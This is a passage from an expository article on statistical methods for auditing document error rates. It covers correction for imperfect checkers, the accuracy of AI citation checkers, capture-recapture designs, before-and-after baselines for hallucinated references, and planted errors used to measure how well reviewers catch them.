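If the auditors find no errors in a sample of n documents, they can use the rule of three to set the upper 95% limit for the prevalence at 3/n. If the true prevalence is p, the chance that all n documents are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. A clean sample of 1,000 documents is therefore compatible with a prevalence of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 faulty documents in a million.

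In *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, published on the legal news service Law360, Ash (2026) introduces an audit by asking what a careful check of a thousand recent court documents would find. In a random sample of that size, an estimated prevalence of 2% would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish 2% from 5% but not from 1.5%.

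### Correcting for imperfect checkers

Checkers flag some of the faulty documents and, by mistake, some of the correct ones. If p is the prevalence, then

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In an invented example, checkers flag 5% of documents, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 97%. The estimated share of faulty documents is 0.02 / 0.81, or about 2.5%. Out of 10,000 documents, that is 247 faulty ones and 9,753 correct ones. The checkers flag 207 of the faulty documents and 293 of the correct ones, so more than half of their 500 flags are false alarms.

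At a specificity of 95%, false alarms alone would account for all the flags, and the estimate would fall to zero. At 94% the estimate would be negative. Since an error rate can't be negative, that would suggest that the assumed specificity is too low or that the sample had unusually few flags by chance. Sensitivity matters far less here, and lowering it from 84% to 74% raises the estimate only from 2.5% to 2.8%. Specificity matters more because nearly all the documents are correct when errors are rare, so even a small false alarm rate produces many flags.

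Auditors seldom know the specificity exactly, and this uncertainty can easily exceed the uncertainty from sampling. With 3,000 documents, the 95% interval around 2.5% is 1.5% to 3.4% if the sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. If the auditors estimated the specificity from 500 correct documents, 15 of which the checkers wrongly flagged, the interval widens to between 0.4% and 4.5%.

The simplest remedy is to have experts re-examine every flagged document. If they reliably reject the false alarms, specificity is close to 100% and the formula becomes the confirmed share divided by the sensitivity. Dividing by the sensitivity also corrects the rule of three. If a review with 60% sensitivity finds no errors in a sample of 1,000 documents, the upper limit on the share of documents with errors is 0.5% instead of 0.3%.

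The inspector's detection rate still has to be estimated. Gadrich and Katriel show that one inspector's counts cannot determine the defect rate when the detection rate is unknown, since 30 errors found could be all of 30 or half of 60. If a second inspector independently checks the same sample, capture-recapture can estimate the total number of errors, but the estimate will still be too low if both inspectors miss the same subtle errors.

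### How accurate AI citation checkers are

Checking thousands of briefs by hand is slow, so an AI system might be used instead. Liu and colleagues tested this on 390 short texts, mostly excerpts from briefs into which they had inserted errors. Their best system for finding errors was an agent, a program in which a language model searches databases and reads court opinions over many steps. With GPT-5 as the model, it found 84.4% of the errors. This figure is the sensitivity per error, which computer scientists call recall. The agent caught every non-existent case and mismatched name, 95.2% of misquotes and 83.2% of misrepresentations, but only 52.8% of wrong page references.

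It also raised many false alarms. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, was 40.8%, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 55.0%. A newer system, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.8, had a precision of 76.1% and an F1 score of 68.8%, but its recall was lower, at 62.8%, and it found 3.6% of the wrong page references.

The agents had trouble with page references partly because about a fifth of the opinions they retrieved from free sources had no usable text or no page numbers. But when Verma gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page, they still missed many errors. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma replaced a citation with one from an unrelated document. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They often missed these errors because they accepted a page that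 was on the right topic but did not support the claim. Telling the models to verify that the cited page itself supported the claim raised detection by 7 to 36 percentage points, but it also increased false alarms.

None of these precision figures would apply in an ordinary court. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into half of the excerpts from briefs to balance the test, and state that this does not reflect real error rates. For every 100 errors in the test, the GPT-5 agent made about 84 correct flags and 122 false ones. With the same correct citations but a tenth as many errors, it would make about 8 correct flags and still at least 122 false ones, so its precision would fall from 41% to about 6%. The F1 score would also fall, but recall would stay the same if the errors were of the same kinds.

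The Rogan-Gladen formula needs specificity, which Liu and colleagues do not report. Verma reports it, and *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) gives the raw counts for it. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools for checking scientific references on a set of 104, of which 33 were problematic. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. The last column of the table applies the measured rates to a hypothetical collection in which 2% of citations are wrong.

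| Checker | Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that would be right at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | Wrong pages, court opinions (Verma) | 59.8% | 86.9% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Wrong pages, court opinions (Verma) | 36.5% | 95.9% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Wrong pages, briefs (Verma) | 82.7% | 88.1% | 12% |
| RefChecker | Scientific references (Badalova and Mayr) | 97.0% | 49.3% | 4% |
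| HalluCiteChecker | Scientific references (Badalova and Mayr) | 54.5% | 71.8% | 4% |

An auditor using GPT-5.4 to check citations in court opinions would flag 14.0% of them if 2% had a wrong page number and 13.1% if none did. A small error in the estimate of the model's specificity would hide this difference.

An auditor also can't safely reuse the specificity from a published test, because it depends on the documents being checked. Liu and colleagues' test set contained 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, did not find. The GPT-5 agent wrongly flagged 25% of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash 66% and Claude Code 11%. Filings that cite many unpublished decisions would therefore produce more false alarms than filings that cite famous cases. Sensitivity can also change with document length. The test excerpts had a median of two citations, while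 the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. In the categories they examined, over a third of the GPT-5 agent's misses occurred because it ran out of steps.

False alarms also add up within a document. Suppose a checker has a specificity of 99%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of correct citations, and a brief contains 30 citations. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that a correct brief gets through without one is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At Claude Opus 4.6's specificity of 95.9%, the chance would be 28%.

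AI checkers are much more useful for deciding where people should look. In an invented audit of 3,000 briefs, an AI checker flags 300, and lawyers read all of them and confirm errors in 50. The lawyers also read a random 300 of the 2,700 briefs that the checker passed, and find errors in 2. Each of those 300 represents nine briefs, so the checker missed about 18 faulty briefs, which brings the total to about 68, or 2.3%. The lawyers read 600 briefs instead of 3,000, and didn't have to assume a sensitivity or specificity for the checker. However, the interval is wide, from about 55 to 115 faulty briefs among the 3,000, because the estimate of missed errors is based on only two faulty briefs.

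Courtready did something similar to the first half of this in Canada. Its software compared the name of every cited case with its neutral citation, the code that a court assigns to a ruling, in nearly 2,500 Federal Court decisions from January 2025 to August 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*). Staff then read the decisions by hand and found 38 wrong citations in 38 decisions, about 1.5% of the total. Because Courtready checked every decision, the result has no sampling error, but it excludes mismatches that the software missed and all other types of citation error.

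There is no sign that AI caused any of the 38 errors, and Macintosh Zheng reported them partly so that nobody would blame AI for innocent mistakes. The GPT-5 agent also found more than ten typing errors in briefs from before 2022, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. An audit of AI-assisted work will include human errors like these.

### Combining an audit with existing reports

A random audit can also measure how many errors the existing reports catch. Lyles and colleagues developed a design for this in 2022, which Ge and colleagues describe and extend. They call the random sample the "anchor stream". The design works when there is a complete list of the documents and the auditors draw their sample after the reports come in, without letting the reports influence which documents they pick.

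Suppose a court has 10,000 documents, and people have already reported errors in 100 of them. Auditors check a random 1,000 and find 30 faulty documents, 10 of which are among the 100. (All these numbers are invented.) The other 20 are errors that nobody had reported. Since the auditors checked a tenth of the documents, there should be about 200 such errors in the whole collection. In symbols,

N = reported + (unreported errors in the sample) / ψ = 100 + 20 / 0.1 = 300

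where ψ is the share of documents in the sample. Existing reporting therefore catches about a third of faulty documents.

The Lincoln-Petersen formula also gives 300 (100 × 30 / 10). It assumes independence, which was doubtful for pharmacists and coders, and for judges and opponents, but random sampling guarantees it here. Even if the reported errors are all glaring and some reports led to others, a reported document is no more likely to enter the sample than any other.

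The estimates agree but differ in precision. The variance of the anchor stream estimate is 20 × (1 − 0.1) / 0.1² = 1,800, so the standard error is about 42 and the 95% interval is 217 to 383. The standard error is about 51 for the random sample alone, without the reports, and about 62 for Chapman's version of capture-recapture. The anchor stream is more precise because it counts the 100 reported errors as known and estimates only the rest. Its advantage grows as people report a larger share of the errors. If people had reported 200 of the 300 errors, and the sample contained 10 unreported ones, the standard error would be 30.

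The anchor stream design also works when no brief appears in both the sample and the database, which is likely with a database as small as Charlotin's. If the database listed three faulty briefs from a court and the sample included none of them, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would require dividing by zero. The anchor stream estimate would be 3 plus the number of unreported faulty briefs, scaled up from the sample. The analyst would first have to trace each decision in the database to the brief it concerned, because the audit and the database must count the same thing.

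Some reports may be wrong, and the audit can correct for this too. To estimate breast cancer recurrences, Ge and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 patients in May 2022, and trained staff reviewed the patients' medical records. The share of sampled reports that the review confirms is an estimate of the share that are right overall. In the court example, if the auditors confirmed only 8 of the 10 reported documents in their sample, the 100 reports would count as 80 errors and the total would be 280. But ten documents are too few for a precise estimate, because 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true share from about 44% to 97%.

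The estimate is accurate only if the auditors find nearly all the errors in the documents they check. Suppose they find all 10 reported errors but only 12 of the 20 unreported ones, because the unreported errors are subtler. The estimate falls to 100 + 120 = 220, so existing reporting seems to catch 45% of faulty documents when it actually catches a third. Random selection prevents the reports from influencing which documents the auditors check, but the auditors can still miss errors in those documents.

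### Confidential files, cost and errors that leave no trace

Outsiders can audit court filings because most are public, but they can't audit clinical notes or a law firm's internal advice. Hospitals and firms would have to run those audits themselves, and they have an interest in a low error count. As a partial safeguard, an outside statistician could draw the sample from a list of document numbers and define in advance what counts as an error, while the institution's staff read the files and release only the counts.

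Checking takes a lot of time and money, even when the files are public. If 3,000 briefs contain 30 citations each and a checker needs five minutes per citation (invented figures), one reading takes 7,500 hours, or about four years of one person's work. A second independent reading doubles that. There are also database fees. Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per query and that PACER, the American federal courts' own system, charges by the page. Most courts and hospitals would probably do better to check 750 documents thoroughly and accept a margin of error of one percentage point than to check 3,000 in haste, because a larger sample doesn't make checkers less likely to overlook errors.

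Some errors can't be found by reading the file, however carefully. Hicks writes that AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to "arguments that quietly hurt the client", and that many of them, though not all, can be caught by checking against court records. A brief that leaves out the client's best argument may contain no false citations. CourtListener has no information about whether a precedent is still good law, so an auditor who checked every citation there and nowhere else could pass a brief built on an overruled case.

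Auditors can't find an AI scribe's omissions by reading the medical note alone, and a hospital may keep recordings of only some consultations. If the hospital chooses these consultations at random, with the patients' consent, auditors can check the notes against the recordings and estimate how many omissions the other notes contain. Recordings that doctors choose to save are not a random sample, and the doctors who save them may also be the ones who check their notes most carefully.

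## Measuring the rise in errors above the level before AI

An audit of finished work finds both human and AI errors, and often nobody can tell which are which. Analysts may not need to separate them if people already made the same type of error before AI. They can run the same check on work from before and after AI was adopted, and treat the rise in errors as an estimate of how many AI added.

In an invented example, a court's staff look up 100,000 case citations from briefs filed in 2021 and can't find 400 of them. Most of the 400 are typing errors or real decisions missing from the database. The staff then look up 100,000 citations from 2025 and can't find 900. If typing errors and gaps in the database are as common as before, they account for 400 of the 900, and the other 500 are the excess. The staff can estimate this excess without identifying which 500 citations make it up. The margin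 of error from chance alone is about 70 either way (1.96 × √1,300), or more if the bad citations cluster in a few briefs.

Even a poor check can measure the rise in errors if its sensitivity and specificity are the same before and after AI. Its false alarms then largely cancel out, and the rise in flagged items equals the true rise multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is also the divisor in the correction for imperfect checkers.

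### An audit of 111 million references

In the largest use of this method so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from four collections. arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science) and bioRxiv (biology) hold preprints, which authors post before peer review. SSRN holds working papers in social science, law and the humanities. PubMed Central holds published biomedical articles, of which the researchers used a random tenth.

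They looked for one type of error, a reference whose title does not exist, and narrowed the candidates in steps:

1. They dropped the 18.2% of references that had no title.
2. They searched two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of references.
3. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%.
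4. The model extracted the titles again where software had misread them, and a second search cut the share to 1.54%.
5. They searched Google Scholar for the rest. They accepted a title if it was there as a paper, or if at least three other records mentioned it. With a lower threshold, an invented reference could have passed merely because Google Scholar had picked it up from the paper that cited it.

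Some real works still went unmatched. Their share was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it climbed most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* gives the regression that measures the climb:

U = α + ε + γ + η

U is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 if it is matched. The constant α is the starting level, ε is the difference between the month in question and November 2022, γ adjusts for the journal or conference that the reference names, and η is whatever remains. The adjustment is needed because some journals, especially those not in English, are hard to find in the catalogues. If scientists began citing them more often, the unmatched share would rise even if AI had no effect.

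The researchers call the excess, ε, the hallucination rate. Multiplying it by the number of references in a month gives the number of hallucinated citations.

| Collection | Excess in August 2025 | Hallucinated citations that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The SSRN rate is the highest, but it comes from only about 40,000 references (767 / 0.0191). The PubMed Central count is evidently scaled up from the random tenth to the whole library.

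The headline estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 is partly a projection. The monthly estimates end in August, and the researchers extended them to December with an exponential growth curve. Even if the monthly total had stayed at its August level of 12,738, the last four months would have added about 51,000, so the projection probably accounts for more than a third of the annual figure. Extending the curve into 2026 would be riskier still, because authors may well become more careful. According to Tay, arXiv now bans authors for a year if their papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as hallucinated references.

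To test the estimate, the researchers also had eight students search the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection. If the method works, the share of these references that don't exist should equal the excess divided by the total unmatched rate, or 500 / 900 = 56% in the court example. In all four collections, the prediction fell within the margin of error of the students' results. This is the best evidence that the baseline had not moved far, although samples of 100 can't rule out a moderate shift. If typing errors and database gaps in the court example had grown from 400 to 480, the true share would be 47%, which a sample of 100 could not reliably distinguish from 56%.

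### How many errors moderators and journals removed

Running the same comparison before and after a check measures how many errors the check removes. Zhao and colleagues did this twice.

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before posting them, and the researchers obtained 30,981 that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025 the hallucination rate in rejected papers was 2.2%, several times the rate in accepted ones. But far more papers are accepted than rejected, and the researchers estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations passed moderation. They then traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the published articles. Of the hallucinated citations in the preprints, 85.3% were still there.

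So moderation stopped about 21% of non-existent citations, and 15% disappeared between preprint and publication. These figures are close to a direct estimate of p₁, the share of errors that someone notices, which cannot be calculated from counts of reported errors. They do not measure it exactly, because some citations were removed without anyone noticing they were false. arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists or look at every submission, so they stopped many false citations by rejecting papers for other faults. Authors revising a preprint may also cut a passage without knowing that its reference was invented. Both would make detection look better than it is.

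The bioRxiv figure is also biased in the other direction. Of 9,245 preprints with unmatched references, only 3,992 had been published by December 2025. Journals may have rejected some of the others because a reviewer noticed the false references, and the calculation omits those cases.

Hospitals that keep both the AI draft and the signed note, and law firms that keep drafts of their briefs, could make a similar comparison. They would learn how many errors their staff remove, which outsiders can't see.

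### Why other audits give different figures

A second large audit covered much of the same biomedical literature but found far fewer errors. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published it as a letter in *The Lancet* in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they began with references that had an identifier, a code that should lead to one article. Software compared the title in the reference with the title of the article the code led to. If the titles differed and the cited title was in none of four databases, the researchers counted the reference as fabricated.

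Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, a rise of about tenfold. The "12-fold" rise cited in news reports refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025.

Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which is 0.013% of the roughly 390,000 references that their software could check in that many papers. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central, 0.27%, is about twenty times as high. Most of the gap could come from the 23% of references that Topaz and colleagues excluded because they had no usable identifier. Invented references are probably more common in that group, since a work that doesn't exist has no valid identifier. If about 1.1% of the excluded references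 were invented, both studies would be right. Topaz and colleagues found that 91% of their flags were correct, but Practical Neurology notes that they didn't check how many fabrications they missed.

Whatever the true number, very few of these errors had been publicly recorded. *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the 2,810 affected papers when the researchers checked in February, so a register of corrections and retractions would have contained fewer than 60 of them.

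The figures are higher in computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from six conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged references it could not find in databases, and the researchers checked each paper's flagged references by hand until they found a non-existent one or had checked them all. The share of papers with at least one non-existent reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 (20 papers) to 2.59% in 2025 (275 papers). The researchers call this a lower bound, partly because they looked only at references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences. Even so, the 2025 share is about twelve times the biomedical one. Computational linguists may use language models more, but the gap may also be partly because this audit did not require references to have an identifier.

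*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) audited conferences on AI and computer security. Its count of hallucinated references also included real titles with substantially wrong authors. In 2025, roughly one paper in twenty at two of the conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, had at least two hallucinated references. The audit used RefChecker, which wrongly flagged half the good references in Badalova and Mayr's small test. RefChecker must have done much better here, since the audit usually counted less than 1% of all references as hallucinated. An extra web search for doubtful cases probably helped.

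| Audit | What counts | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Rise in titles that no database contains | References | 0.21% to 1.91% (August 2025) |
| Topaz and colleagues | Identifier leads elsewhere and title is in no database | Papers with at least one | 0.04% (2023), 0.36% (early 2026) |
| Sakai and colleagues | No such work, or at least two key details wrong | Papers with at least one | 0.28% (2024), 2.59% (2025) |
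| Russinovich and colleagues | No such work, or wrong authors | Papers with at least two | About 5% at two conferences (2025) |

An audit's error count can change several-fold depending on how it treats half-correct references. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) examined 100 titles that GPT-5.1 had suggested and that software could not match. Of these, 28 referred to no existing work, 51 were garbled titles of real works, and 21 were correct. An auditor could report 28 errors, or 79 if the garbled titles were included. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found the opposite mixture in computing education papers, where real titles were credited to researchers who had not written the works. Zhao and colleagues would have accepted such references because they compared only titles.

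### What can distort the estimate

Without a baseline, auditors can mistake faults in their detection software for AI errors. The first version of a 2026 preprint reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research could not be resolved, and treated this as a sign of widespread hallucination. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, re-examined the same surveys and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations that the first version had called phantoms was fabricated. The software had several faults, including misreading identifiers. Running it on surveys from 2021 would probably have exposed the problem, because it would have reported many phantoms there too.

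Subtracting a baseline removes only the faults that occur at a constant rate, and Sakai and colleagues' data show how much can remain. Their software flagged at least one reference in 14.3% of papers in 2024 and 18.1% in 2025. At the 2024 rate, it would have flagged 1,517 of the 10,606 papers from 2025, but it flagged 398 more than that. Checking by hand, the researchers confirmed only about 246 more affected papers than the 2024 rate would predict. The excess from the software alone is therefore about 60% higher than the confirmed excess. Either the baseline had risen, perhaps because authors cited more preprints, or the cautious hand check missed real cases.

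Indexing delays can also raise the estimate. When researchers check all their references at about the same time, the databases have had three years to add works from 2022 but only months to add works from 2025. Recent works have also had less time to collect three mentions in Google Scholar. Researchers could avoid this by checking each year's references after the same delay.

False entries in the databases have the opposite effect, making the estimated excess too low. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a non-existent paper that other papers had cited. As such entries multiply, a check against these databases will accept more invented papers as real.

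Even a correctly measured rise in errors may have causes other than AI. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills, which are businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts. They found two authors who shared 11 papers containing 15 fabricated references. Paper mills can also use AI, so the two explanations overlap. The mix of authors has changed too. On arXiv, authors who cited hallucinated works had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, and newcomers may make more mistakes even without AI.

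A comparison group helps separate these causes. Suppose the unmatched share rises by 0.4 points in fields that use AI heavily and by 0.1 points in fields that hardly use it (invented figures). The difference of 0.3 points is a safer estimate of AI's contribution than the full 0.4. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate this difference, but they found higher hallucination rates in arXiv subfields where more of the writing appeared to be AI-assisted (a correlation of 0.44). This makes it unlikely that indexing delays or paper mills explain most of the rise.

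AI can also prevent human errors, so the excess measures only the net change in errors. If people made 10 errors per 1,000 documents before AI, and afterwards people make 4 and AI makes 12, the excess is 6, half the number of AI errors. This hardly affects estimates of non-existent references, which were rare before AI. It could matter a lot for ordinary slips, since CIDRAP cites reviews in which about one in four references in medical journals contained an error. An AI system that corrected many of these errors while inventing a few references could produce a negative excess.

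### Legal and medical errors with a usable baseline

This method works in law or medicine only if people made the same type of error before AI, records exist from both periods, and the same check works on both sets of records. It also helps if the error used to be rare.

Non-existent cases in court filings meet these conditions best. Courts keep old briefs, legal databases can serve as the catalogue, and invented cases were very rare before 2022. An analyst would look up the citations in random samples of briefs from 2019 to 2021 and from 2025, as in the example at the start. The analyst should compare the two periods separately for lawyers and for people who represent themselves, since AI may have encouraged more people to file on their own. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for court filings. Zhao and colleagues expect errors of this kind to be more common in legal filings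 and clinical notes than in science, where checking is easier, but they did not measure either. Their argument is weaker for case citations than for clinical notes, because cases are indexed and the opposing side has a reason to check them.

Old links often stop working, so a dead link in a brief or report is not by itself evidence of AI. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified a link as hallucinated if the archive had no copy from any date. By this test, 3% to 13% of the web addresses in answers from ten AI systems had probably never existed. Researchers can use the test to distinguish each invented link from an expired one without records from before AI, but a real page that nobody archived would count as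 invented.

Clinical notes have fewer usable baselines. One possibility is to count statements that the rest of the record contradicts, such as a physical examination recorded in the note of a telephone consultation. Software could search for these in old and new notes. The count in old notes would not be zero, because doctors' templates produced such errors long before AI. Omissions are much harder to measure because few hospitals have recordings of consultations from before they bought an AI scribe.

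Misread holdings are also hard to count because someone has to read each cited case. Lawyers were stretching precedents long before AI, and a small rise is hard to detect above a high baseline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11%, reviewers would have to check nearly 15,000 citations from each period, compared with fewer than 1,000 for a rise from 0.1% to 1.1%. They would also have to read old and new briefs in random order with the dates hidden. Science has the same problem. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that invented references are "low-hanging fruit" and that inaccurate or biased AI citations of real work are a bigger problem that nobody is close to being able to detect.

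A comparison of wrong diagnoses before and after AI could be biased in either direction. Doctors may discover a mistake only months later, or never, so recent years look better than they were. If AI leads doctors to order more tests, they will also discover more old mistakes, and the recorded error rate could rise while care improves. Changes in patients, treatments and diagnostic criteria also change the baseline error rate. A hospital that introduced AI in some departments before others could use the later ones as a comparison group, but it would still need a way to establish correct diagnoses without relying on the AI.

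## Planting known errors to measure how often reviewers catch them

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some and counting how many they find. This works even for errors that left no trace in old records, such as omissions from clinical notes, which can't be studied by comparing periods. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method for software in 1972, and programmers call it error seeding. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) describes inserting known errors into a program at random, then having testers look for both the inserted errors and the program's own.

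Planting known cases also works for counting people. *Does demography have a role in measuring homelessness?* describes counts in which trained staff dress and behave as if they were homeless, then report whether anyone counted them.

### From planted errors to an estimate

In an invented example, a law firm plants 40 errors in AI-drafted briefs before its reviewers check them. The reviewers catch 12 of the planted errors, or 30%, and also find 60 real AI errors. If they caught 30% of the real errors too, there were about 200, and they missed 140. In symbols,

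N = n × S / s = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

where n is the number of real errors found, S the number planted and s the number of planted errors found. The planted errors do the same job as marked fish, and s/S is an estimate of p₁, the share of errors that someone notices. Unlike capture-recapture with two reviewers, this takes only one review, and nobody has to match two lists.

With only 40 planted errors, the catch rate is uncertain. Wilson's 95% interval for 12 out of 40 runs from 18% to 45%. Dividing the 60 real errors the reviewers found by each of these rates gives a range of roughly 130 to 330 real errors, so the reviewers missed somewhere between 70 and 270. Luck also affects how many real errors they found, which widens the range slightly, to about 125 to 350. If the firm had planted 160 errors and the reviewers had caught 48, the range of 130 to 330 would have narrowed to about 160 to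 260.

Planting errors can also reveal a blind spot that comparing the overlap between sources would miss. In the earlier example, three AI checkers with a shared blind spot found 655 of 1,000 errors, and the overlap formulas gave an estimated total of only 700. If a tester had planted 200 errors with the same mix of kinds as the real ones, the checkers would have caught about 131 of them, and the estimate would have been 655 × 200 / 131 = 1,000. However, a tester can only plant kinds of errors that somebody has thought of.

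### What physicians missed in a simulation

Biro and colleagues used this approach to test doctors in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the design. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors:

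- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug

According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the errors on average. Only one physician fixed all four, so the rest each sent at least one faulty reply.

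Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least four others edited each draft but left the error in, so an edit doesn't show that a reviewer caught it.

These results are good evidence against assuming that a doctor's review catches nearly everything, but much weaker evidence that doctors generally catch a third of errors. If the 80 reviews of faulty drafts (20 physicians, four drafts each) were independent, the 95% interval for the catch rate would be about 24% to 44%. But the reviews covered only four errors, and a different four might have been much easier or harder to spot. To address this, researchers would have to plant more errors of more kinds, since recruiting more physicians wouldn't help.

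The simulation also can't show how doctors behave when a real patient is waiting for the reply. They might be more careful because the consequences are real, or less careful because they are busy. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in the study may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. The researchers chose to put errors in four of the 18 drafts, and if errors are rarer in practice, doctors could be even less vigilant.

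But doctors can also ignore a draft. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports on more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. Clinicians who had access to AI drafts used them only about 20% of the time. If the drafts they ignored were mostly the bad ones, fewer errors reached patients than the simulation suggests.

### Evidence from real clinical notes

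Nobody knows in advance where the errors in real notes are, so researchers have to find them first. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, relied for this on the doctors who had seen the patients. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of these and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe wrongly included something said during the visit or attributed it to the wrong person. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

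Those percentages include only errors that the physicians noticed. The physicians had been present at the visits, which helps with spotting invented details, but they typically rated the drafts about four hours later, and nobody compared the drafts with recordings. If, for example, they noticed only half of the omissions, the true figure would be 36% instead of 18%. The same physicians also had to review their notes before signing them. A physician who missed an omission while rating a draft would probably miss it again when signing, so the ratings tend to leave out the errors that end up in signed notes.

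The physicians' choice of drafts could bias the result in either direction. The project team asked each physician for 20 ratings, but the median number provided was 11. If physicians were more inclined to rate drafts that had annoyed them, the scribe would look worse than it was. If they skipped long and complicated visits, where a scribe can make more errors, it would look better. All 31 physicians had also volunteered to try the scribe.

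Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, avoided relying on memory by checking notes against transcripts. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes. AI models proposed possible errors and then tried to refute them. In 31.3% of the 565 notes, there was at least one error they failed to refute. Omissions appeared in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in the Davis pilot. But the share of notes with any error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard the AI reviewers applied, so the similarity in omission rates may be a coincidence.

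Both studies examined drafts. Good data on signed AI notes still seem to be missing, and Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, call for research that tracks errors after notes are signed.

The closest measurement predates language models. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) compared 217 dictated notes from 2016 with the original audio at each stage of editing. The notes contained 468 clinically significant errors after speech recognition, 41 after professional transcriptionists edited them, and 21 after physicians signed them. The physicians' review removed about half of the remaining errors, though these were probably harder to spot than the ones the transcriptionists had corrected. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because when two checkers reviewed the same 33 notes, each missed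 about 22% of the errors the other found.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, cites the same data as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. The share of notes with a clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. But transcriptionists accounted for most of that fall, bringing the share down to 14.7%, and a doctor who uses an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist.

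Hospitals can measure editing more easily than errors, but the two are only loosely related. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, either because the drafts were good or because nobody read them closely. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 713 edits to 200 AI-drafted notes. Tests, procedures and other orders accounted for 40% of the edits, and medication for 27%. The study sampled only notes that clinicians had edited and did not look for remaining errors, so its data show only what clinicians catch. In the simulated consultations of *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians often edited an AI system's notes, but an independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in measures of care quality. A tester who plants errors in a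 draft knows what the reviewer should have changed.

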